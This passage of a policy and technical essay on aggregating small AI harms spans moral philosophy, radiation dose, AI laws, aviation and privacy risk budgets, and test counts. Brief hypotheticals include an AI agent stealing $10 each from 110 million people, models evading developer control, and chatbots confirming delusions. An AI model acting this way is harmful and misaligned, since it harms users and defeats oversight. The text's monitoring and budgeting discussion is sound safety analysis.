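Shelly Kagan gave perhaps the best reply in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). If a victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, some turn of the switch must have changed the report. Each torturer therefore risks making a perceptible difference, so turning the switch is already wrong by ordinary reasoning about expected harm. If Kagan is right, we don't need a special principle about sets of acts, but an operator still has a reason to count small harms, each at its expected size.

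Parfit's example supports adding up the small harms to one person, such as a user whose beliefs shift slightly in each of fifty conversations, but not adding up harms across different people. All the small effects in the example fall on the same thousand people, and each of them ends up in severe pain. It doesn't show that a brief twinge for each of a million people is as bad as agony for one person.

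T. M. Scanlon denies that they are. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones, who works in the transmitter room of a television station, and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his view, people have to be able to justify a principle to each person affected, and they compare objections one person at a time. No viewer has an objection as strong as Jones's, and the viewers can't pool theirs. (Scanlon does allow numbers to matter when the harms are of similar seriousness.)

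Alastair Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) contains a powerful objection to the view that small burdens can never outweigh a death. A lower speed limit on motorways would save lives and delay each driver only a little, but few people think governments must keep lowering it until nobody dies. If the view were right, current speed limits would be hard to defend, and so would a chatbot that is useful to a billion people and occasionally contributes to a suicide.

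Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) offers a way to accept the speed limit without adding up the drivers' minutes. Frick judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. If everyone gains time from a faster road and bears a tiny extra risk, the policy may be in each driver's interest. In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. A parent thinking only of their own child could reasonably prefer the second, and Frick thinks a government may choose it for all the children, although about 1,000 will die.

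An obvious objection to Frick's view is that everyone knows that about 1,000 children will die. Sophia Reibetanz argued in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that if a policy is certain to harm somebody, that person's objection has its full weight even if nobody can yet identify them. Frick's view also gives a government that wants to use the second vaccine a reason not to test the children, because if doctors could identify the 1,000 in advance, the vaccine would no longer be in every child's interest. A chatbot company could likewise avoid finding out which users are prone to delusions and then describe everyone's risk as tiny.

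Frick's partial answer is that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage of carrying it out. This rules out, for instance, a lottery that drafts people into lethal medical experiments, because the state would have to act against a person it has already identified. Similarly, once a company's detectors flag a user as possibly psychotic, the company can't justify that user's risk by citing the average risk for all users. Frick's approach also depends on each person getting something in return, and people who never use the system may not.

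A common cause can make many deaths happen together without changing any one person's risk, and a test based on individual prospects won't reveal this either. So someone who accepts Frick's view as a guide to fairness still needs a separate limit on the risk of a very large total harm.

### How radiation protection uses a sum

The question of small harms to large populations arose in radiation protection long before it arose in AI. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Publication 103) assumes that at low doses, each increase in dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion. The Commission (ICRP) is an independent body whose advice underlies most national rules on radiation. On this assumption, the doses to all the people in a group can be added to give the collective effective dose, measured in man-sieverts. The estimated risk of cancer and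 heritable disease, weighted for severity, is about 5% per sievert.

Suppose 5,000 workers each receive 20 millisieverts, and 10 million members of the public each receive 0.01 millisieverts, roughly what natural background radiation delivers in a day and a half. Both groups have a collective dose of 100 man-sieverts. At a risk of 5% per sievert, that gives about five serious cases in each group.

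ICRP considers this calculation a misuse of collective dose for the second group, and advises against computing cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. Assuming that harm is proportional to dose hides large biological and statistical uncertainties at such doses. Multiplying by 10 million does not reduce these uncertainties, and people who quote the result tend to leave out the caveats. If the exposure continues far into the future, nobody knows how many people it will reach or what doses they will receive.

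Collective dose is still useful for choosing between two ways of doing the same job, especially when the people exposed are workers. For example, an engineer can compare two repair plans by the total radiation dose the crew would receive under each. The comparison depends only on the difference between the two totals, so any exposure common to both plans cancels out. The follow-up report, ICRP (2021), keeps collective dose for this purpose.

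To prevent misleading sums, ICRP asks analysts to state the time period and the range of doses. When doses vary widely, analysts should split them into bands that each span no more than two or three orders of magnitude, and give the number of people, the mean dose and the uncertainty for each band. The workers and the public in the example would belong in different bands. When the collective dose is smaller than the reciprocal of the risk per sievert, here 20 man-sieverts, the expected number of extra cases is below one, and ICRP notes that the most likely number is zero.

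This argument is about evidence rather than morality. If the proportional assumption is true, the small doses harm about five people whether or not anyone can identify them. The warning therefore gives little reason not to add up Fleet A's underpayments, because a million losses of ten cents come to exactly $100,000. It gives more reason not to multiply a doubtful estimate of slight belief distortion by a billion users. An AI company could follow ICRP's practice by reporting mild, moderate and severe cases separately, with a period and a number of people for each, instead of combining them into one score.

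In addition to using the sum, ICRP recommends limits on each person's total dose from regulated sources, excluding doses to patients. It also recommends restricting the dose from any one source so that the cheapest plan doesn't leave a few people with most of the exposure. For AI, this suggests combining a cap on harm per person with a limit on the expected shortfall of the total, and using the plain sum mainly to compare options. Fleet A would exceed the cap per person, and Fleet B might exceed the limit on expected shortfall.

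Even in radiation protection, limits per person are hard to apply across sources. ICRP says that regulators can rarely measure a person's exposure from every source, and it assumes that one source will usually dominate. That assumption fails for an applicant whom twenty employers reject, since each rejection contributes about equally to the harm. ICRP also warns against artificially dividing a source to avoid protective action, as an operator might split a fleet to hide its value-at-risk, and against combining sources to exaggerate the need for action. It offers no formula for grouping sources and expects regulators and operators to agree on a grouping in good faith.

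### Single incidents in California and New York

Laws on advanced AI also contain aggregation rules, though their authors don't use that term. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". Under the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

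- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft was broader, covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", although its threshold for deaths and injuries was higher, at more than 100 people (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, July 2025 analysis). The words "scheme, or course of conduct" were gone by the committee's September analysis. The committee says the legislature narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns and mentions changes to several definitions, but it gives no specific reason for removing these words.

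Suppose an AI agent steals $10 from each of 110 million people, or $1.1 billion in total. If it takes the money in one night through one software flaw, a court could plausibly call that a single incident. If it takes the money over a year in unrelated transactions, the developer has a good argument that no single incident came near $1 billion. The July wording would probably have covered both cases. The law's definitions don't specify when several events count as one incident, so much would depend on whether a court thinks a common cause is enough to make them one.

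Even without the single-incident wording, the law would not cover most thinly spread harm, because its list of conduct would still exclude it. For example, rejecting the same applicants everywhere or confirming a user's delusions is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes. Some smaller events can be counted through incident reports. Developers must report any loss of control that causes a death or an injury, even to one person, and from 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with aggregated information about such incidents. But the law sets no limit on their number.

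New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction. The original act, as quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended act adopts California's term and specifies harm from a single incident. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also has California's thresholds and three kinds of conduct. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

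The single-incident wording is practical because a developer can assess scenarios such as a biological attack in advance, and an investigator can establish what happened afterwards. If the threshold covered all harm over a year, a company with a billion users might cross 50 serious injuries through ordinary mistakes, and the law would then treat it like the maker of a dangerous weapon. That is a reason to write a separate rule for accumulated harm, which neither state has done.

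### Reach and scale in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering totals, because its definition of systemic risk doesn't require harm to come from a single incident or reach a minimum number of victims. The definition, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on or use the model.

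The Act's introductory text supports a broad reading. *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the spread of false or discriminatory content as an example and describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A million slightly distorted answers could therefore count as a systemic risk in principle.

A regulator would face two obstacles. First, the harm has to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which would exclude the game-based hiring software in the pymetrics study, however many applicants it rejects. Second, the Act has no rule for adding up harms. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it sets no unit, period or limit on the total, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same million answers.

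Companies may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations, so it could capture a campaign made of many small conversations. It fits less well when a chatbot tends to agree with its users and nobody has a strategy. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, considering features such as whether a risk depends on the model's reach and whether its effects compound. The EU's regime is the only one of the three that could plausibly capture harm from many small events, but it does not define how much harm is too much.

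### A rule for individually minor actions

US environmental law once had a rule for this problem. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major actions before deciding on them, but it doesn't dictate the decision. A 1978 regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, *Cumulative impact*, 2010) required agencies to consider an action's effect together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. The regulation stated that such impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

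Guidance from the Clinton White House archive explains why this was necessary. More than 400 federal, state and local agencies might make decisions that affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. The delta can deteriorate even if no agency approves anything very harmful, which the guidance calls "the tyranny of small decisions", a phrase borrowed from the ecologist William Odum. The regulation covered this case because it counted other people's actions and did not require a single incident, but like the AI laws, it set no cap.

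The definition is no longer in force. The first Trump administration repealed it in 2020 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that had written the regulations, revoked all of them. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026) confirmed the revocation. The council had concluded that it may lack authority to bind other agencies.

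The Supreme Court also narrowed the underlying duty. In *Seven County* (May 2025), it held that agencies need not consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review, according to Harvard Law School's summary. The school's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* follows the changes to the regulations. *NEPA’s Shrinking Horizon* (2026) describes what remains as the statute, the Court's interpretation of it and each agency's own procedures.

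Those procedures are changing too. In February 2026, the Interior Department dropped its requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (Anchondo and Farah, 2026) reports that the federal energy regulator announced in June that it would curtail cumulative reviews of new energy projects.

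Supporters of the repeal complained of delay, and a duty to account for everyone else's projects does take time to fulfill. A similar duty on AI companies would be hard to fulfill because it would require combining competitors' records.

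## How is a population-level risk budget set and divided?

A risk budget is a limit on fleet-wide harm that is divided among the parts of a system or spent one episode at a time. An engineer designing a braking sensor can do little with a limit on the whole fleet's yearly harm. The engineer needs a target for that sensor, and the targets for all the parts have to add up to the limit. Aviation regulators have divided such budgets from the top down since the 1960s, and data privacy researchers have the best theory of how to spend them.

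### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

In the US and Europe, the maker of a large passenger aircraft must show that any system failure likely to kill several people has a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on its rule 25.1309, traces the number to Concorde. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. From this, they reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

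That target limited a sum, the combined probability of every system failure that could bring down the aircraft. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, explains the difficulty: nobody can tell whether a design meets the target until all its systems have been analysed together. The British therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic "failure conditions" and gave each an equal share:

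(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

After that, a manufacturer could certify an aircraft by meeting each share, without adding them up again. *AMJ 25.1309* acknowledges that the number 100 is arbitrary. If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total risk from its systems is three times the original target. The FAA also accepts estimates up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are imprecise. It warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and keeps them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record.

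Engineers divide each share further. They list the combinations of component failures that would cause the condition, add up the probabilities and compare the sum with the target of one in a billion per hour. A design can meet this target on average while leaving some aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. The first is hidden, occurs four times in a million hours and could go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 0.4%. The second has a chance of 2.5 in 10 million on a 2.5-hour flight. Together they have a chance of one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per hour, which is within the target. The FAA still rejects the design because it requires the chance of the hidden failure to be at most 1 in 1,000. Checking for that failure every 250 hours would meet this limit.

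The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added limits on such hidden failures to US rules and brought them closer to the rules of EASA, the EU's aviation regulator.

The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure. An AI fleet that runs on one model would struggle to meet this rule, because a defect in the model could cause failures in every copy.

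### What a rate per hour leaves open

The limits depend on severity. The table shows how many occurrences each limit allows over 361 million flight hours. Large commercial jets had flown more than that by 1992, according to Weener, a Boeing engineer.

| Worst effect of the failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Expected occurrences in 361 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 361,000 |
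| Major: distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 3,610 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 36 |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 1 in a billion | 0.36 |

Each figure applies to a single failure condition in its class. The FAA requires no calculation for minor conditions because it considers ordinary industry practice good enough. That is sensible for aircraft, since a little discomfort on many flights doesn't add up to a crash. A regulator who copied the scheme for AI would leave most thinly spread harm out of the calculation, because it is minor in each episode.

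The FAA also defines its limits in words. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. This definition limits the total number of occurrences, while the numerical limit is a rate, so the two agree only if the fleet is small enough. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A condition at the numerical limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that time. If the manufacturer sells 10,000 aircraft, the chance rises to 53%, and the condition no longer meets the definition in words. Even in the smaller fleet, 100 conditions at the numerical limit would cause 7.5 accidents on average.

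The FAA says meeting the numerical limit isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. This protects against a wrong estimate, but it doesn't require a manufacturer to lower the allowed failure rate as sales grow.

The airline industry faced this problem in the 1990s. According to ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*, the US fatal accident rate had stopped falling while airlines expected traffic to double in 15 to 20 years. If the rate stayed constant, accidents would double too. TIME's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reports that Boeing projected the world could have 20 to 25 fatal crashes a year by 2005, up from about 13 in the 1980s. In 1997 a White House commission on aviation safety, with this growing count in mind, set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. At that lower rate, twice the traffic would have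 two-fifths as many accidents.

### Dividing an AI budget by exposure

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar procedure for AI. A regulator publishes an acceptable probability of failure, and the developer then tests whether the system meets it. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. Glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise from an ageing sensor may degrade the camera's images.

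Let w_i be the exposure weight of condition i, meaning how often the car encounters it, and p_i the probability of failure under that condition. Write δ for the permitted probability of failure overall. The budget is then

w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_k p_k ≤ δ.

Levy and Perl set δ at one in a billion per hour of operation, following aviation. They give no values for glare or scratches, so suppose that glare is present 5% of the time, scratches 1% of the time and noise always, and that each condition gets a third of δ. The brake may then fail 6.7 times per billion hours of glare, 33 times per billion hours with a scratched lens, and 0.33 times per billion hours because of noise. A rarer condition gets a looser limit because the same failure rate adds less to the total.

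The result is only as accurate as the weights. If somebody drives where glare is present 20% of the time, the glare term quadruples and the total doubles to two in a billion, although the brake is unchanged. Aviation controls the weights more tightly. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some conditions, such as 1 in 100 per flight hour for icing with unusually large droplets. For conditions without an accepted figure, a manufacturer must justify any probability below 1. When a failure can happen only in certain phases of flight, the FAA also wants the design to meet the limit in those phases, so that hours of uneventful cruising can't lower the average risk. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to let harmless coding requests offset bad answers to people in crisis.

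The list of conditions must also be complete. If the brake fails only when glare hits a scratched lens, that combination needs its own term.

The units also differ. Levy and Perl's statistical test estimates the probability that a random disturbance makes the network misclassify an image, but δ is a probability per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If one misclassified image were enough to cause a failure, the limit per image would be about one in 100 trillion. A real brake would use several images in a row, so the true limit per image would be less strict, but someone has to work it out before comparing the two numbers.

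The test also assumes that the network's scores for its most likely wrong answer follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation. Levy and Perl report that this assumption often fails for language models when testers add random typos to the input. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but an error of that size is two million times a limit of one in a billion. The certificate doesn't cover attackers or conditions outside the agreed list. Levy and Perl describe the brake as a proof of concept, and a certificate for a real one would also need an enormous number of tests.

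Aviation's failure rate allows more total failures when it is applied to something used for more hours. At one in a billion per hour, a single catastrophic condition would have occurred about 0.36 times in all the hours jets flew up to 1992. Cars in the United States run for roughly 100 billion hours a year, so the same rate would allow about 100 brake failures every year.

### Dividing a failure probability over parts and time

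In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) divide a risk budget among an AI system's datasets, hardware and models. They define risk as expected harm and set a maximum for each component. A monitor watches the system's inputs and outputs, estimates how much risk comes from each component, and intervenes if an estimate gets too high, for example by requiring human approval for risky decisions.

Let δ now be the permitted probability that any component exceeds its maximum at any of the next T time steps. There are 3T ways for this to happen, one for each component at each step. If the operator gives each an equal share, the limit is

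δ/(3T).

The chance of at least one breach is then at most δ, by the union bound. If δ = 1%, each share is 1 in 15,600 for a year of weekly steps (T = 52) and about 1 in 2.6 million for a year of hourly steps (T = 8,760). The operator can use unequal shares, as long as they sum to at most δ.

The theorem requires the monitor to estimate these tiny probabilities accurately. If the monitor can understate them by some known margin, the operator has to subtract that margin from each share, so with hourly steps the margin can't exceed 1 in 2.6 million. The theorem also requires that the operator always have an intervention available that lowers the estimates far enough. Banerjee and Raju say that operators have to establish both conditions for each system.

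Risk divides less naturally between the components of an AI system than it does in aviation. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice learned from bad training data, the harm could count against either the dataset or the model. Banerjee and Raju call their split operational rather than causal, and their limit on the whole system's risk includes an allowance for interactions between components.

CENTRY's guarantee also applies to the risk at each step, not to the total harm over time. If the maximum is $10,000 of expected harm per week, a system can comply all year and still have expected harm of $520,000. An operator who wants a yearly limit has to divide both the allowed harm and the allowed probability of a breach over the 52 weeks.

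### From a yearly limit to a limit per conversation

The chatbot considered earlier has 6 billion conversations a week, or 312 billion a year. Suppose its developer accepts at most B = 1,000 expected serious failures a year. Without further division, the limit per conversation is 1,000 divided by 312 billion, or about one in 312 million.

The developer can do better by looking at what people talk about. Suppose 1% of conversations involve someone in a crisis, and failures are hardest to avoid there. The developer keeps 200 failures in reserve for problems nobody has thought of, and divides the rest:

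| | Conversations a year | Failures allowed | Limit per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 3.12 billion | 500 | 1 in 6.2 million |
| Everyone else | 308.88 billion | 300 | 1 in 1.03 billion |
| Reserve | | 200 | |

This is Levy and Perl's weighted sum with conversations in place of hours. The developer can use it to work out how strict each test has to be, but somebody still has to justify the choice of 1,000.

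If traffic doubles and both kinds of conversation stay at their limits, expected failures rise from 800 to 1,600. That exceeds the budget of 1,000 by 600, even if the developer gives up the whole reserve, which would cover growth of only 25%. To stay within the budget and keep the reserve, the developer has to halve both limits, to 1 in 12.5 million and 1 in 2.06 billion, and then show that the model meets them.

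Expected failures can exceed the budget even if traffic doesn't grow. If the share of conversations with people in crisis rises from 1% to 2%, expected failures rise to about 1,300. The developer therefore has to record the traffic and mix of conversations assumed for each limit, and recalculate the limit when either changes. Without these figures, a per-conversation limit can't be traced back to a yearly total.

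### Several developers and no common limit

If each developer has a budget of 1,000 serious failures a year, ten developers can all stay within budget and together cause 10,000. The permitted total rises by 1,000 with each additional developer, including when one company splits into two.

Aviation has the same gap. The FAA says it aims for no catastrophic condition ever to occur on any aircraft the standard covers, but it judges compliance separately for each type of aircraft. A manufacturer has to make a sufficiently conservative case for its own type but doesn't have to account for other manufacturers' aircraft.

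Separate budgets can fail badly when harm arises once combined activity passes a threshold. If two AI companies each limit their users to a total of 750 filings a day, the public office described earlier could keep up with either company's filings but not with both.

US air pollution law shows one way to limit total harm as well as the harm from each source. From 1971, federal standards limited how much sulphur dioxide a new coal plant could emit per unit of fuel energy, so emissions could still grow as plants burned more coal. In 1990 Congress added a cap on power plants' total emissions, eventually set at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. The government divided the total into allowances, gave most of them to existing plants according to their past fuel use, and let companies trade them. A new plant had to get its allowances from existing holders, so it didn't raise the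 total.

AI developers could in principle trade allowances for serious failures, but this would be much harder to enforce than trading sulphur dioxide allowances. Smokestack instruments measure sulphur dioxide continuously, whereas a developer may never learn that a conversation contributed to a suicide. Allowances based on past use would also favour the largest companies, and trading doesn't prevent harm from falling mostly on a few people. A common cap would best start with harms that can be counted, such as fraudulent payments.

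### Small losses of privacy

Differential privacy limits what anybody can learn about one person from published statistics. It needs a theory of how privacy loss adds up across answers, because many harmless-looking answers can together reveal a secret. If a company publishes its headcount and average salary the day before and the day after one employee leaves, anyone can calculate that employee's salary.

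Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the definition in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and a procedure M that gives partly random answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible answers,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here ε limits privacy loss, whereas earlier it was the cap on harm per episode. With ε = 0.01, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by at most about 1%. For example, a hospital can add random noise, typically about 100 up or down, to the number of patients with a disease before publishing it. The noise hides any one patient's presence but barely changes a count of 50,000.

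Under the basic composition theorem, privacy losses add up. If an analyst asks k questions and each answer is ε-differentially private, the answers together are kε-differentially private. For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the total is 100. That guarantee is worthless, because it lets one person's data change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^100, a number with 44 digits.

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a better bound in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010). The advanced composition theorem allows a small extra probability δ′ on the right-hand side of the definition. In return, the total privacy loss is at most

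ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With δ′ set at one in a million, the first term is 5.26 and the second 1.01. The total is about 6.3 instead of 100. This limit is meaningful, but the protection is still not strong, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 520.

The improvement comes from random losses cancelling each other. Suppose the analyst asks one person 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a program reports each true answer with probability 50.25% and the opposite with probability 49.75%. Each report has a privacy loss of +0.01 if it is true and −0.01 if it is false. The two are almost equally likely, so they largely cancel, and the average loss per report is 0.00005. Over 10,000 reports, the expected total is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The basic theorem gives a limit of 100 because it allows for the case in which every report is true.

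The saving is limited because the first term grows with the square root of k, while the second grows in proportion to k. After a million questions the bound is about 153, and two-thirds of it comes from the second term.

### Choosing a budget and stopping when it is spent

Someone has to choose how large the budget should be, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. For its 2020 redistricting data, the US Census Bureau chose a total of 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing, and divided each part among levels of geography and types of table. It had earlier tried 12.2 and raised it after users of the data asked for more accuracy, so they clearly influenced the limit. A loss of 19.61 allows a factor of about 300 million in the worst case, though the real protection is probably much better.

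Once there is a budget, a privacy filter can enforce it. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth, Ullman and Vadhan, 2016) defined filters for analysts who choose each question, and how much privacy to use on it, after seeing the earlier answers. The simplest filter keeps a running sum and refuses any question that would take it over the budget, so the sum stays within the budget whatever the analyst chooses. If the budget is 1 and an analyst has used 0.9, the filter allows another question that uses 0.1 but refuses one that uses 0.2.

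Keeping the square-root saving is harder, because the advanced theorem assumes that the number of questions and the privacy loss from each are fixed in advance, while an analyst could use earlier answers to decide when to stop and how much of the budget to use next. Rogers and colleagues found a filter that achieves nearly the same saving without this assumption. *Fully-Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas, Rogers and Wu, 2023) closed the remaining gap.

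A filter protects people only if nobody keeps refilling the budget. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues reported that Apple limited the privacy loss from each piece of data to 1 or 2, but that the total could reach 16 a day. The budget was renewed daily, so the loss could reach 480 after 30 days. Apple disputed the findings. A daily budget doesn't limit the total loss if the number of days is unlimited, just as an accident rate doesn't limit the total number of accidents if flight hours are unlimited.

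### What carries over to harm

Basic composition carries over completely because caps on harm add up just as privacy losses do. If each of N episodes is capped at ε, their total harm is at most Nε. The simple filter carries over too. If an operator knows the most harm the next episode could do, a program can add that amount to what earlier episodes have used and refuse to start the episode if the sum exceeds the budget B. This works even if users or agents choose their actions in response to earlier ones. Run-time ledgers for AI agents are based on this idea.

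The most harm an episode could do is much easier to know in privacy than in AI safety. The hospital knows the privacy loss of its answer because it chose how much noise to add. An AI developer can know in advance that an order will cost at most $50,000, but nobody can calculate how much a conversation might distort someone's beliefs. A filter that relies on poor estimates will enforce the wrong total.

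The square-root saving doesn't carry over to harm, because it depends on privacy losses that can be negative and nearly average out to zero. A harmless conversation doesn't cancel the harm done in another. Suppose each episode has an even chance of costing one cent or nothing. After 10,000 independent episodes, the expected total is $50, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. The chance variations largely cancel, but the expected total still grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

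An operator can still gain something from the same mathematics. Suppose no episode does more than ε harm, and the expected harm of each one is at most μ, whatever happened in earlier episodes. A standard result, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, then says that with probability at least 1 − δ′ the total is at most

Nμ + ε√(N ln(1/δ′)/2).

If harm per episode is capped at one cent and averages a tenth of a cent, and δ′ is one in a million, 10,000 episodes cost at most $12.63, compared with $100 if every episode reached the cap. For 100 million episodes the limit is $100,263, and nearly all of it comes from the first term, the average harm times the number of episodes. The operator of a large fleet therefore has to reduce one of those two to lower the total.

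The condition on μ is also hard to meet. If a defect in a shared model has just caused harm in several episodes, the expected harm of the next episode is higher than usual, and the inequality no longer applies. In privacy, the designer can guarantee the condition because the program draws fresh noise for every answer.

### Separate accounts

Privacy losses add up only for people whose data are used more than once. If two hospitals with no patients in common each publish statistics about their patients, each patient's loss comes from only one hospital. McSherry's *Privacy Integrated Queries* (2009) calls this parallel composition. Caps on harm per person work the same way, so a million users who each lose a cent satisfy a cap of one cent per person. Their losses still total $10,000, so parallel composition doesn't help with a limit on total harm.

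Most people's data are held by many organisations. Suppose a hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy each publish statistics about the same patients with a privacy budget of 1. Each can prove that it kept to its budget, but the combined loss can reach 3, which allows a factor of 20 instead of 2.7. With twenty such organisations, the factor is about 485 million. The composition theorem gives this total, but no filter stops it, because each organisation's filter covers only that organisation's questions.

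A common filter would need an account for each person, which every organisation would check before using that person's data. Feldman and Zrnic showed in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (2021) how a single data holder can keep individual accounts and exclude people from further analyses once their budgets are used up. The balances have to stay secret because they depend on people's data, so sharing them among hospitals, insurers and pharmacies would reveal some of what the budget was meant to protect.

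## How much testing would establish a fleet-wide failure rate?

A developer who has divided a yearly budget into per-conversation limits still has to show that the model meets them. The simplest evidence is a long series of tests without a failure, and a short calculation gives how many tests are needed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests, each with the same probability p of failure, and none of them fails. The probability of that result is

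(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

If each test independently has a small probability p of failure, the chance that n tests all pass is about e^(−np). This chance equals 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If p were greater than 3/n, n clean tests would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, and call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, for example, the bound is 1%.

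The 95% means that the procedure gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the tests.

Suppose an operator accepts ten serious failures a day across a billion daily episodes. The failure rate must then be at most 1 in 100 million, and the operator needs 300 million tests with no failures to establish that. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 474 million tests, and one that allows two needs 630 million.

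Passing such a test is harder than meeting the limit. A model exactly at the limit, with an average of one failure in 100 million episodes, has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million without a failure. A model needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 billion, almost 30 times lower than the limit, to have a 90% chance of passing.

### What the tests would involve

An operator whose fleet runs a billion episodes a day has enough computing power for 300 million tests, because the fleet handles that many episodes in about seven hours. In Broadwater's experiments, each test used about 1,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), including those used by a second model to judge the answer. At that rate, 300 million tests would use 540 billion tokens.

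Judging the answers is a bigger problem. If the judge catches only half the failures, the operator needs twice as many clean tests for the same bound. If it also raises a false alarm once in 100,000 tests, people have to review 3,000 false alarms.

The tests also have to be independent. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks. Cases from the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so the benchmark estimates the uncertainty in its results by resampling whole tasks. If a developer writes 1,000 scenarios and rewords each one 300,000 times, the resulting 300 million tests may provide little more evidence than 1,000 tests would.

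Finally, the tests must resemble actual use. In the earlier example of a chatbot's yearly budget, the limit for conversations with people in crisis was one failure in 6.2 million. Establishing that rate would take about 19 million conversations without a failure. Testing with real conversations would expose vulnerable people to the failures the test is meant to find, and simulated conversations may leave out whatever causes those failures.

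### From flight computers to driverless cars

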